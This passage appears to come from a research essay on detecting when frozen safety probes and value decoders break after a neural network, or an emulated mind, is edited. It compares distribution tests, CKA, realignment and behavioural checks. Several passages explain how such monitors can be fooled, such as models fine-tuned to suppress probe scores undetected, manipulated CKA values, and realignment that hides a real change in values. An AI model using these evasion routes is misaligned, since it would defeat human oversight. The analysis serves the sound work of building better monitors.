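T is the frozen threshold, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with subscript 1 for before the update and 2 for after. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The numerator estimates the new model's false-positive rate by assuming its scores are normally distributed, and the denominator does the same for the old model. The researchers average G over five probes and raise an alarm if the average is at least 2 or at most 0.5, the same limits they used to define a damaged threshold.

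Suppose that harmless prompts had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with the threshold at 2.33. If an update raises the mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the estimated false-positive rate rises from 1.0 to 3.2 percent and G is 3.3. If only the mean changed, G would be 2.1. The change in spread also mattered in real updates. The false-positive rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 combinations of update and layer. A related model that used only the change in mean estimated the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 32 of these combinations, and one that also used the change in spread did so in 103.

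Shire and Kim tested the check on all 156 combinations from their first group of updates. They calculated G from one set of harmless prompts and measured the actual damage on another. On average, 103 of the 156 thresholds counted as damaged.

| Check | Damaged thresholds flagged | Undamaged thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting false positives directly | 93.6% | 88.6% |
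| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found about five more damaged thresholds than the estimated-rate check, but it raised about 24 false alarms, compared with five for the check. The extra false alarms may come from shifts that are large enough to trigger the test but have little effect on the false-positive rate. With 1,000 prompts before and after the edit, an increase of 0.16 standard deviations in every score produces a gap of 0.064 between the two cumulative distributions, which is enough for an alarm at the usual 5 percent level. The same shift raises a false-positive rate of 1 percent only to 1.5 percent. Doubling the rate would take an increase of 0.27 standard deviations.

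Counting the false positives directly worked about as well as estimating them. It is also simpler and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But it misclassified some thresholds, because a rate of 1 percent leaves few false positives to count.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence. The method uses labelled cases from before a change to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy. After the change, the share of new, unlabelled cases above the same threshold is the estimate of the classifier's accuracy. On a range of mostly image datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Those tests changed the inputs and kept the classifier fixed, whereas an edit changes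 the network that produces the decoder's inputs.

In the two-activation example, the method estimates 92 percent accuracy after edit A, but the true figure is 75 percent. After edit B it estimates 84 percent, and the true figure is 50 percent. After edit C it still estimates 97.7 percent, although only 2.3 percent of readings are right. The method fails because a displaced decoder can remain confident. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports the same problem in a safety classifier that takes embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) as input. Under the largest simulated drift, only 36 percent of the classifier's high-confidence predictions were correct.

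In Shire and Kim's tests, however, average thresholded confidence performed poorly mostly because of its alarm level. It ranked damaged thresholds above undamaged ones slightly better than the estimated-rate check did (AUC 0.965 versus 0.952). A different alarm level might have made it competitive, but choosing one would have required examples of known damage.

The estimated-rate check performed unevenly across models. When Qwen's developer turned a base model into a chat model, about three of the 15 layers examined had damaged thresholds, and the check caught one of them on average. The check also uses only harmless prompts, so it can measure false alarms but not missed detections.

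This check needs no new labels, but it relies on someone already knowing that the stored prompts are harmless. For an attitude decoder, the closest equivalent would be neutral stimuli, such as a choice between two identical mugs. If the emulation is still indifferent to these, the check would catch even edit C. The half-turn moves the indifferent cluster from −1 to +1, so the decoder labels 97.7 percent of neutral stimuli "averse", up from 2.3 percent. Comparing a single group of known attitude before and after the edit avoids the symmetry that hides edit C when both groups are mixed.

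### Why harmless changes raise alarms

An edit can move activity a long way in directions that the decoder ignores. In the two-activation example, adding 1 to the second coordinate changes no scores but gives a divergence of 2, more than any of edits A to C. The same happens in language models. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral for 25 steps on general instructions, the average activity for harmless prompts in one middle layer moved a straight-line distance of 29 standard deviations across all 4,096 dimensions. Fine-tuning on safety data moved it by 51. Both movements were nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, with cosines of about 0.001 and 0.04 (a movement straight along it would have a cosine of 1). The small difference in angle mattered more than the difference in length. The probe's detection rate rose by 4 percentage points after the general training and by 27 after the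 safety training.

Monitoring the score avoids this kind of false alarm, but in T11, decoder output alone tracked performance much less well than activity did. A reasonable compromise is to treat a change in the scores as an alarm and a change elsewhere in the activity as a reason to run further checks.

A change in stimuli can also look like a broken decoder. Suppose the emulation was averse to half of the proposals in the reference set, but after the edit it is monitored in daily life, where it is averse to three quarters of the proposals it meets. A working decoder will then output "averse" 74 percent of the time, almost the same rate as the broken decoder's 75 percent on the original proposals after edit A. Pun and colleagues saw a similar problem when they restricted the reference to movements in one direction. The divergence rose and generally tracked performance less closely.

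A shift in the data can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the system that prepares the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes, then reproduces the shift on older data with known labels to estimate its effect. The keepers can rule out a change in stimuli more easily, by presenting exactly the same reference set before and after the edit. To judge whether the remaining shift matters, they could apply the observed changes in mean and spread to the stored activity and count how many of the old readings change. This would show how those changes affect the decoder, provided that the original attitudes still apply.

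Changed behaviour is harder to rule out. If an edit removes a phobia of spiders, activity in response to spiders should change, and an alarm on those stimuli would be a sign that the edit had worked. The emulation might also go to places it used to avoid, and these new experiences would affect its activity. *Metaplasticity and continual learning* (2025) describes how firing statistics in living brains drift even when the task and surroundings stay the same. The rate of drift can differ between contexts in the same subject, possibly because it depends on what the subject is doing. A comparison with an unedited copy is therefore most informative if both copies have been doing similar things.

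A second test can filter out some of these alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) finds that, for models that make predictions from tables of data, a label-free test for shift often went off when accuracy had not dropped. On two of the datasets with harmless shifts, covering credit default and hospital readmission, the test gave a false alarm every time. Requiring a second statistic to agree removed 62 percent of the false alarms on the credit data and all of them on the readmission data. Across harmless shifts, it raised the average rate of correctly giving no alarm from 50 to 83 percent. Requiring two tests to agree can never produce more false alarms than using either test alone, but it can miss more real failures.

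### When the distribution stays the same but the meaning changes

Research on data that change over time calls the problem with edit C real drift, a change in the relation between the data and the right answers. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes this from virtual drift, a change in the data. Methods that don't use labels test for virtual drift. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), they rely on the two kinds often occurring together, and they cannot detect real drift when the distribution of the data stays the same.

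An exact half-turn is unlikely to happen by accident. The natural drift and fine-tuning described so far mostly produced shifts and partial turns, which usually leave some trace in the distribution. But a turn is harder to detect when the distribution is symmetric. Cells in the motor cortex prefer different directions of movement, and if those preferences are spread evenly, the distribution of activity looks much the same from every angle. Wilson and colleagues suspect that this is why a repair method that matched new activity to old failed on the day when T5's activity had changed most. Several rotations, only one of them correct, would have fitted almost equally well.

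A person who controls the edit can also hide a change on purpose. Shire and Kim trained modified versions of Mistral to lower the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompt without changing its scores for the others. For one of the three targeted categories, detection fell by at least 10 percentage points in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUC criteria or the estimated-rate check. The estimated-rate check could not measure the missed detections directly because it used only harmless prompts.

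Keepers who stored the score for each stimulus can compare the old and new scores proposal by proposal, which is more informative than comparing the two distributions. Edit C would be obvious, because almost every "averse" would have become "indifferent" and vice versa. But the comparison would not show whether the decoder or the mind had reversed. A complete reversal of someone's attitudes may seem hard to believe, but if only the scores for proposals about deceiving colleagues had changed sign, either explanation would be plausible.

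Activations can match perfectly on every proposal even if the edit has changed how they affect behaviour. Suppose an edit does not touch the units that the decoder reads, but reverses the effect of their outgoing connections, so that a state that used to make the mind avoid deceit now makes it more willing to deceive. The units respond to each proposal exactly as before, at least until the changed behaviour feeds back into their activity, and the decoder still reports aversion with the same scores. To discover this change, the keepers would have to examine other parts of the network or the emulation's behaviour.

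## Comparing the edited network's representations with the original's

Unlike comparisons of distributions, measures of representational similarity take into account which stimulus produced which activity. They compare two networks by looking at which stimuli evoke similar patterns of activity in each, and which evoke different ones. Researchers use them to compare artificial networks with each other and with brains. A high similarity score after an edit is weak evidence that the old decoder still works, because the standard measures ignore the shifts and rotations that make frozen decoders fail.

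### Three measures and what they ignore

All three measures start from two tables of activity, X for the original network and Y for the edited one. Each table has a row for every stimulus and a column for every unit.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every pair of rows in X, so 200 stimuli give 19,900 distances. It does the same for Y and then correlates the two lists, often by rank. A score of 1 means the pairs of stimuli that were furthest apart before the edit are still the furthest apart. Shifting or rotating all the activity together doesn't change the distances, so it doesn't affect the score. If the correlation is by rank, stretching that keeps the distances in the same order doesn't affect the score either.

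Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts each column's average, then calculates

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of XᵀY measures how strongly one unit of the original network varies with one unit of the edited network, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1 and does not change when either network's representations are shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled.

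The Procrustes distance comes from turning one table to fit the other. After subtracting the averages and scaling both tables to the same overall size, it finds the rotation or reflection R that brings Y closest to X and reports the distance that remains:

d = min ‖X − YR‖

If the squared entries of each table add up to 1, d² ranges from 0, for identical arrangements, to 2. Changes that don't affect CKA don't affect d² either.

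Ignoring rotations makes sense for networks trained separately, because the order of their units is arbitrary. But an edited network keeps the original's units, and each weight in the frozen decoder applies to a particular unit. Edits A, B and C from the two-activation example are all rigid movements, so RSA and CKA are exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is exactly 0 for all three, despite the damage to the decoder. The distribution tests at least detected A and B.

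The rotation R is more useful to the keepers than the distance because it measures how far the activity has turned relative to the decoder's direction. The activity turned 90 degrees under edit B and 180 degrees under edit C.

### CKA as agreement between decoders

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that CKA can be interpreted exactly in terms of decoders. A decoding task is any list z of target numbers, one for each stimulus. For an attitude decoder, the target might be +1 for proposals the mind is averse to and −1 for those it is indifferent to. For a given task, each network has a best linear decoder, whose output follows the targets most closely after a penalty for large weights. Its weights are w for the original network and v for the edited one. With the penalty that leads to CKA, and equal numbers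 of both kinds of proposal, the best weights point from the average "indifferent" state to the average "averse" one.

Multiplying the two decoders' outputs for each stimulus and adding up the products gives their agreement on the task:

agreement(z) = (Xw)ᵀ(Yv)

Harvey and colleagues average the agreement between the two networks over random tasks in which the targets for different stimuli are uncorrelated. They also calculate each network's average agreement with itself. Dividing the first average by the geometric mean of the other two gives CKA.

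Each decoder in this calculation is fitted to the network it reads, so v is a refit decoder. If an edit rotates the activity, v rotates with it and gives the same outputs as before, while the frozen decoder stays fixed. A CKA of 1 therefore means that newly trained decoders would work as well as the old ones did before the edit, but it doesn't show whether the old ones still work.

CKA also averages over a vast number of decoding tasks, and in nearly all of them the target is an arbitrary list of numbers that no one would want to decode. Suppose a network's activity varies equally and independently along 100 directions, one of which carries its attitude to deceit. An edit replaces the activity along that direction with unrelated values. Any decoder of the attitude, frozen or refit, now performs at chance, but with plenty of stimuli CKA is still 0.99. In general, CKA falls by the squared variance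 along the affected direction divided by the sum of the squared variances along all directions. If the attitude's direction had only a tenth of the variance of the others, CKA would be 0.9999.

Using the agreement score for the one task that matters avoids this averaging. The keepers could take the decoder's stored scores as the targets z and calculate the agreement for those alone, divided by the size of the two sets of outputs so that perfect agreement is 1. That still compares refit decoders, so they would also need the correlation between the frozen decoder's old and new scores on the same stimuli:

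| | CKA | Agreement of best decoders for this attitude | Correlation of frozen decoder's old and new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A (shift by +1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit B (quarter-turn) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit C (half-turn) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Scrambling 1 direction in 100 | 0.99 | about 0 | about 0 |

Together, the last two columns distinguish a signal that has moved, as in edit B, from one that is gone. Neither column detects edit A, because a uniform shift in the scores does not change a correlation, so the keepers should also compare the average scores.

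Harvey and colleagues also define a worst-case score, the lowest agreement on any task of a fixed size. It equals the smallest eigenvalue of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X), where K_X and K_Y are proportional to XXᵀ and YYᵀ under CKA's penalty. This score is too strict to use as it stands, because it is never above 0, even for a network compared with itself. One possible task gives every stimulus the same target, and once the averages have been subtracted, no decoder can output anything but zero for it. A more practical version would list the attitudes that matter, calculate the agreement for each and report the lowest. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixed sets of tasks as a subject for future work.

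They also proved that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the two networks' best decoders. The reverse holds only if the difference between the networks is concentrated in a few dimensions. Procrustes is thus the stricter measure, but scrambling the direction barely changes it either. The squared distance is 0.02 out of a possible 2, or 0.002 if the direction has a tenth of the others' variance.

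### How the measures perform when the damage is known

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore those that do not. In one experiment they deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those along which its activity varied least. They measured the damage with probes that classified sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. For each similarity measure, the baseline was the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. The CKA distance exceeded its baseline only after 97 percent of the directions were gone, when probe accuracy had already fallen from 80 to 63 percent (chance is 50). The Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline after about 85 percent were gone,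 when accuracy was 70 percent.

The experiment is a hard test for CKA because the deletions began with the directions with the least variance. CKA depends on squared variances, so the directions with the most variance dominate it. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) identifies this squaring as the reason CKA is more sensitive to those directions than Procrustes is. In an artificial example in *Geometric Stability* (2026), where the size of the components falls off as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., removing only the first lowers CKA from 1 to 0.27. By the same arithmetic, removing every component except the first would leave it at 0.96. Whether CKA detects an edit to someone's values therefore depends on how much of the brain's activity those values account for, which nobody knows.

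Ding and colleagues then ranked collections of networks by their distance from a reference network and by how differently they performed. These are the rank correlations between the two, where 1 would be perfect:

| What varied between the networks | What they were tested on | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted directions and training run | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 |
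| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The second row is encouraging because similarity measured only on ordinary sentences partly predicted how the networks would handle unusual ones. The last two rows show that such predictions can fail. An edited emulation could respond normally to every proposal in the reference set and still behave differently in a situation the set leaves out.

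CKA can also raise a false alarm when the frozen decoder works perfectly. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving one group of points away from the rest can greatly reduce CKA even if the same linear classifier still separates the groups by the same margin. In the two-activation example, moving the averse cluster along the second coordinate changes none of the decoder's scores, but CKA falls towards 0.78 as the cluster moves further away. A single outlier can lower CKA even more. If one typical stimulus out of 1,000 moved far enough, CKA would approach 0.001. Davari and colleagues also adjusted networks to give high or low CKA values with little effect on the networks' behaviour, so a person who controls the edit could probably produce a reassuring score.

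A small reference set can make unrelated representations look similar. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), ordinary CKA tends towards 1 even for unrelated data as the number of units grows relative to the number of stimuli. For two networks of P units producing only independent noise, the expected value with N stimuli is about P/(P + N), which is 0.95 for 4,096 units and 200 stimuli. Real activity has fewer effective dimensions than pure noise, which reduces the bias, but an emulated human brain would have tens of billions of neurons, far more than the number of proposals the keepers could present as stimuli. They should use the debiased version of CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1 and corrects this bias.

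Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, later proved that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they are equally useful for every task that depends only on the input. The converse is false, since two networks can differ in details that a task does not need. This result is more favorable to similarity measures than the earlier tests were, but it assumes perfect equivalence and a decoder able to extract all the information in each representation. Almudévar and Ortega stress that similarity depends on the decoder's flexibility, so two representations can be equivalent for a decoder that can adapt but different for a rigid one. A frozen decoder cannot adapt, so the guarantee does not extend to it.

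### CKA and rotation angles after real updates

Shire and Kim's language-model updates allow a direct comparison between CKA and damage to a frozen decoder. When Meta's Llama 3 became Llama 3.1, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer they examined, but the frozen probe's false-positive rate rose to 3.2 times its previous value. In their worst case, a Mistral update that raised the rate about fifteenfold, the lowest CKA at any layer was 0.918. An alarm triggered by CKA below 0.95 would have caught the Mistral failure but missed the Llama one. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also criticizes CKA because its values have no intuitive meaning, and there is no obvious reason to choose one alarm level over another.

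CKA ignores rotation, so the angle through which a decoder's direction has turned seems more relevant. Tsatsos measured this angle between the base models and successors described earlier, using the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each model. The successors' directions were rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the angle did not predict the change in AUC. The four largest rotations, all above 30 degrees, came with AUC changes between −0.011 and +0.010, and the two smallest, both about 17 degrees, came with gains of 0.006 and 0.027.

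Simple geometry explains part of this. If the two kinds of prompt form equal, round clouds, a decoder that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the distance between them. At 30 degrees that is 87 percent, which would lower an AUC of 0.92 only to about 0.89. The probes on the distilled models kept between 88 and 98 percent of the separation, more than expected from their angles in all four families. Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation was in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, which cannot affect its score. He tested only eight successors, with no angle above 35 degrees, so his results don't show that larger rotations, such as edit B's, are harmless.

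The angle also has to be compared with a baseline. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The result also depends on how the activations are scaled. When he compared them without rescaling, the cosine of the angle for a single model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts, because a few units with very large values dominated it.

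Some stages of training rotate a probe's direction much more than others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracks a probe across the training stages of two Olmo models. The probe detects whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Between the base model and the later stages, the cosine similarity of the probe's direction was 0.72 in the smaller model (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 in the larger one (about 34 degrees). Between the later stages, it was at least 0.998 (less than 4 degrees). A decoder trained after the first round of post-training might therefore have needed little correction to its direction after the remaining rounds.

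### Decoders that use relations between stimuli

Because an edit can preserve the arrangement of the stimuli while rotating the whole of it, one option is to build the decoder from the arrangement. The Bakker and Louizos probes that held up better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning work this way. The method begins with a fixed set of examples called anchors, typically 300 of them. For a new stimulus x, the decoder's inputs are the angles between the activity that x evokes and the activity that each anchor evokes:

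r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, aₖ)]

A relative representation describes the network's activity for an input by its angles to the activity for a fixed set of anchor inputs. After an edit, the experimenter presents the anchors again, records the new activity and uses it to recalculate the angles. The decoder's weights stay frozen, but they apply to these angles rather than to individual units.

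Rotations do not change angles, so a decoder of this kind would still work after edits B and C. It might fail after edit A, because a shift changes angles measured from the origin. Subtracting the average activity first would fix that.

These probes can move between models that different companies trained. After transfer, they kept on average at least 85 percent of the above-chance AUC that the same kind of probe achieved on its original model. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between a Llama and a Mistral model with the same number of units. Some of the labels are also closer to state labels than those in most probe studies. One set of probes predicted which answer a model was about to choose in a quiz, which is a fact about the model, although a much simpler one than its values. After transfer, the AUC of these probes was between 0.983 and 0.999.

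The method can also fail without an obvious warning. Transferred probes for predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79, so the information was present but the transferred probes could not extract it.

In a related approach, Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten stored activations, with no loss of performance. Someone could then recompute the direction in the edited network by presenting the same stimuli and combining the new activations with the old weights. They also found that simple transformations of the activity explain part of the poor transfer from some base models to their fine-tuned versions.

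### Realignment and the change it can hide

Realignment keeps the old decoder unchanged and corrects its input. The decoder's maintainers present the same stimuli to both networks and fit a map from the edited network's activity back to the original's. They then apply the old decoder to the mapped activity. The fit pairs the two networks' responses to each stimulus, so it avoids the symmetry problem that may have caused the repair method to fail in T5's motor cortex.

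Duan fitted such maps for 216 combinations of probe and edit, using prompts that he kept separate from the test prompts. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and the maps repaired all of the other 111. He counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of the AUC it had lost or finished above 0.70. This standard was low, but the results were much better than it required. Privacy probes, which had lost between 0.13 and 0.15 AUC, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the edits. The probes became much worse when he used random rotations or matched each prompt with the wrong partner, so the repairs were not an artefact of the fitting.

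Realigning a probe can restore its ranking of prompts without restoring its false-positive rate at the old threshold. Shire and Kim used two methods to realign probes for 27 updated or fine-tuned models, then compared each false-positive rate with its target of 1 percent. With ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large coefficients, all 27 rates were off by a factor of more than 1.5, compared with 13 with a Procrustes rotation. A likely reason is that regression, unlike rotation, produces predictions with less spread than the original data. If the mapped scores have 80 percent of the original variance, a threshold that used to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts will flag about 0.5 percent.

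A simpler repair worked better for the threshold alone. Shire and Kim moved the threshold until 1 percent of the stored harmless prompts scored above it on the new model, and in all nine cases of their first group the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts came within 2 percent of its target. This depends on the stored prompts being harmless. When they replaced ten out of 1,000 with harmful prompts that scored highly, the adjusted probe caught fewer than 2 percent of harmful requests.

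Realignment has a more serious problem when the decoder reads values. Fitting the map assumes that any difference between the old and new responses to a stimulus is a change in how the network represents things. Suppose an edit leaves the representation alone but reverses all of the emulation's attitudes. The activity could be exactly the same as after edit C, but here the frozen decoder is right to report that the emulation no longer minds deceiving its friends. The keepers see that the readings have changed, suspect the decoder and fit a map. The best map is a half-turn, which returns the activity for every proposal to its original position, so the realigned decoder reports the old attitudes with its old confidence and is wrong 97.7 percent of the time.

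The experiments on language models could not have revealed this problem because they used stimulus labels, which an edit cannot change. Restoring the old answer was therefore always correct. An edit can change values, however, and the better the map reproduces a value decoder's old readings, the more thoroughly it can erase a real change. Anchors can also hide a change, because if the attitudes to the anchors and to the new proposal all reverse together, the angles between them stay the same.

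The choice of map affects how much of the edit's effect goes undetected. If there are fewer stimuli than the 4,096 units, a linear map without a penalty can usually reproduce the original activity perfectly, whatever the edit did. Testing the map on stimuli left out of the fitting exposes this overfitting. However, this test won't reveal a change in the emulation's attitude towards every proposal about deceit, because a map fitted to half of those proposals will also undo the change in the other half.

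A rotation is safer because it preserves distances. If the edit removes the aversion to deceit but not the aversion to theft, the deceit proposals move away from the theft proposals and no rotation can bring them back together. The mismatch would appear mainly in the deceit proposals, and their rows of the RSA distance matrix would also change. Fitting maps in both directions may also help, since Almudévar and Ortega showed that a map can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. If the original's activity predicts the edited network's but not the reverse, the edit has probably removed information.

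The best precaution is to fit the map only on stimuli unrelated to deceit, such as faces, sums and choices between mugs, and then apply it to the proposals about deceit. A real change in the attitude to deceit would then still be visible after the map is applied. But unrelated stimuli may produce little variation along the direction that represents the attitude, so the map is likely to be least accurate where the keepers need it most. They would also be assuming that the edit moved the representation of deceit in the same way as the representation of mugs.

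If the frozen decoder's output indicates indifference to a proposal and the realigned decoder's output indicates aversion, either could be right. More analysis of the same activity will not settle which, but the keepers can use such disagreements to choose which proposals to investigate by other means, such as watching what the emulation does when it has a chance to deceive someone.

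## Checking the decoder against behaviour

Behaviour can help settle a disagreement between the frozen and realigned decoders because it does not depend on where in the network an attitude is represented. If the emulation still acts on its attitudes, its actions can show whether those attitudes have reversed or only the decoder's readings of them have. To use this evidence, the keepers need to know how well the decoder's readings predicted the emulation's actions before the edit.

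### Measuring agreement before and after the edit

The keepers start by choosing tasks with definite outcomes. For example, the emulation might be selling a used car with a fault the buyer has not noticed, and it can either mention the fault or keep quiet. The keepers take the decoder's reading while the emulation is considering the situation, and they write down a prediction before it acts. They take the reading this early because a later one might pick up the decision itself, or even the act of speaking.

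About half the tasks should be ones where the experimenters expect the emulation to be averse to the deception. If the emulation refused to deceive anyone in 85 percent of the tasks, a broken decoder that always answered "averse" would match its behaviour 85 percent of the time.

After the edit, the keepers repeat the tasks with the frozen decoder and count the agreements again. Suppose that agreement falls from 85 to 70 percent. With 40 tasks, that is a fall from 34 agreements to 28, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 3. The number of tasks needed in each round is

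n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the agreement rates before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of this size. For 0.85 and 0.70, n is 118.

This formula treats the two rounds as separate samples. If both rounds use the same tasks, the keepers can compare the number of tasks that went from agreement to disagreement with the number that went the other way. If those are 20 percent and 5 percent of the tasks, about 85 tasks are enough to detect the difference.

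Edit A would cause a fall of about this size in the two-activation example. Suppose the emulation acts in line with its attitude 87 percent of the time, and its lapses are unrelated to the decoder's errors. Before the edit, the decoder's reading and the action agree when both match the attitude or neither does. This happens in 0.977 × 0.87 + 0.023 × 0.13 of cases, or 85 percent.

| | Decoder accuracy | Agreement with behaviour |
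|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 97.7% | 85% |
| Edit A (shift by +1) | 75% | 69% |
| Edit B (quarter-turn) | 50% | 50% |
| Edit C (half-turn) | 2.3% | 15% |
| Real reversal of attitudes, decoder intact | 97.7% | 85% |

Edit C was not detectable from the distribution of activity or from CKA, but comparing the decoder with behaviour on a dozen tasks would usually be enough to detect it. A real reversal of attitudes produces the same decoder scores, but agreement between the two stays at 85 percent because the behaviour reverses too.

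All of this assumes the 87 percent figure still holds after the edit. If the edit also cut the link between attitude and action, so that the emulation deceived people at random, even a perfect decoder would match the emulation's behaviour only half the time.

### Agreement with the right thing

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two requirements for psychological tests. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits agree less, even when they use the same method.

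The agreement rate measures only convergent validity. A decoder could reach 85 percent agreement by reading general caution, if cautious people also tend to avoid lying, or by detecting that a proposal involves a lie. The keepers can test for caution with risky tasks that involve no deception, such as climbing a tall ladder. If the readings predict those choices as well as they predict honesty in the car sale, the decoder is probably reading caution. The keepers should also test the decoder on lies that the original person never minded, such as those needed for a surprise party. A decoder that only detects lies would wrongly output "averse" for these.

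The keepers could also ask the emulation how much it minds deceiving people, but an edit can change what its answer means. *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) defines a response shift as a change in the meaning of someone's self-ratings, caused by a change in their internal standards, priorities or idea of what they are rating. A patient who has adapted to a chronic illness may rate their quality of life at 7 out of 10, as before, although their health is worse. An emulation could likewise rate its dislike of deceit at 7 both before and after an edit that weakened that dislike.

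Researchers sometimes ask patients to re-rate their earlier state by their present standards, but this relies on memory, which an edit might also have changed. If the keepers have saved the original emulation, they can ask both versions to rate the same fictional people, such as a salesman who hides a fault in a product. If the edited version judges the salesman more leniently, its standards have probably shifted, and its self-rating is not comparable with the original's.

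One reason to prefer a choice between two actions is that it involves no rating scale. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies to language models the economists' distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. Even choices depend on the wording of the task. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models the same dilemmas with and without a statement of the values behind each option, and measured how often the decision stayed the same. Larger models were generally more consistent. The keepers' tasks should therefore describe the car and the buyer without mentioning honesty.

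### How well brain activity predicts people's choices

Several experiments have tested whether brain activity recorded while people are not choosing can predict their later choices, a useful precaution because the readings cannot simply reflect the act of choosing. In *Choice from Non-Choice*, Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011) showed people 20 consumer items in a brain scanner and measured activity in two regions associated with value, the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum. Afterwards, the participants chose between every pair of items twice. The researchers predicted that each person would choose the item from each pair that had evoked more activity.

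These predictions were right 56 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, according to a reanalysis by Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*. For the items furthest apart in a person's ranking, the figure was 83 percent, but this probably rests on few choices, because a ranking of 20 items has only one pair at the maximum distance. Other experiments did slightly better:

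- Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, also used responses from people who were not making decisions. Their method selected the most useful points in the brain scan, and it predicted 61 percent of an individual's choices.
- Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2 percent accuracy.
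- Knutson and colleagues (2007), in *Neural predictors of purchases*, found that activity just before a decision helped to predict whether people would buy a product, beyond what their own reports predicted.

Participants' inconsistency explains little of the shortfall. In the 2011 experiment, they changed their minds on 9.3 percent of repeated choices. If each choice had the same independent chance of departing from a person's usual preference, that chance would be about 5 percent, so a perfect decoder could have predicted about 95 percent of choices. Webb and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to error in the brain measurements, which biases the estimated link between activity and choice towards zero. They also found that the scans predicted choices barely as well as price and quality ratings did, but combining the two worked better than either alone.

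An emulation's keepers could read every simulated neuron exactly, so they wouldn't have the scanner's errors, but they would still need a much better decoder than these. By the formula above, they would need more than 300 choices in each round to detect that a decoder with 61 percent agreement had failed completely and fallen to 50 percent. For a decoder that started at 56 percent, they would need more than 1,000. The decoders in the published experiments predicted choices between snacks and consumer goods, and a decoder of moral attitudes might do better or worse.

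### Preference probes in language models

Probes in language models predict choices much more accurately. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave Google's Gemma-3 (27 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 (122 billion) a choice between two tasks to do. They used these choices to estimate a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activity at the end of the task's text, before the model responded.

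On new tasks, the correlation between the probe's readings and the utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of the probe's training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. To check discriminant validity, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a separate model that only encodes text. This probe could learn which kinds of task Gemma or Qwen usually chose, but it had no access to their internal activity. It predicted both models' utilities less well than the first probe did.

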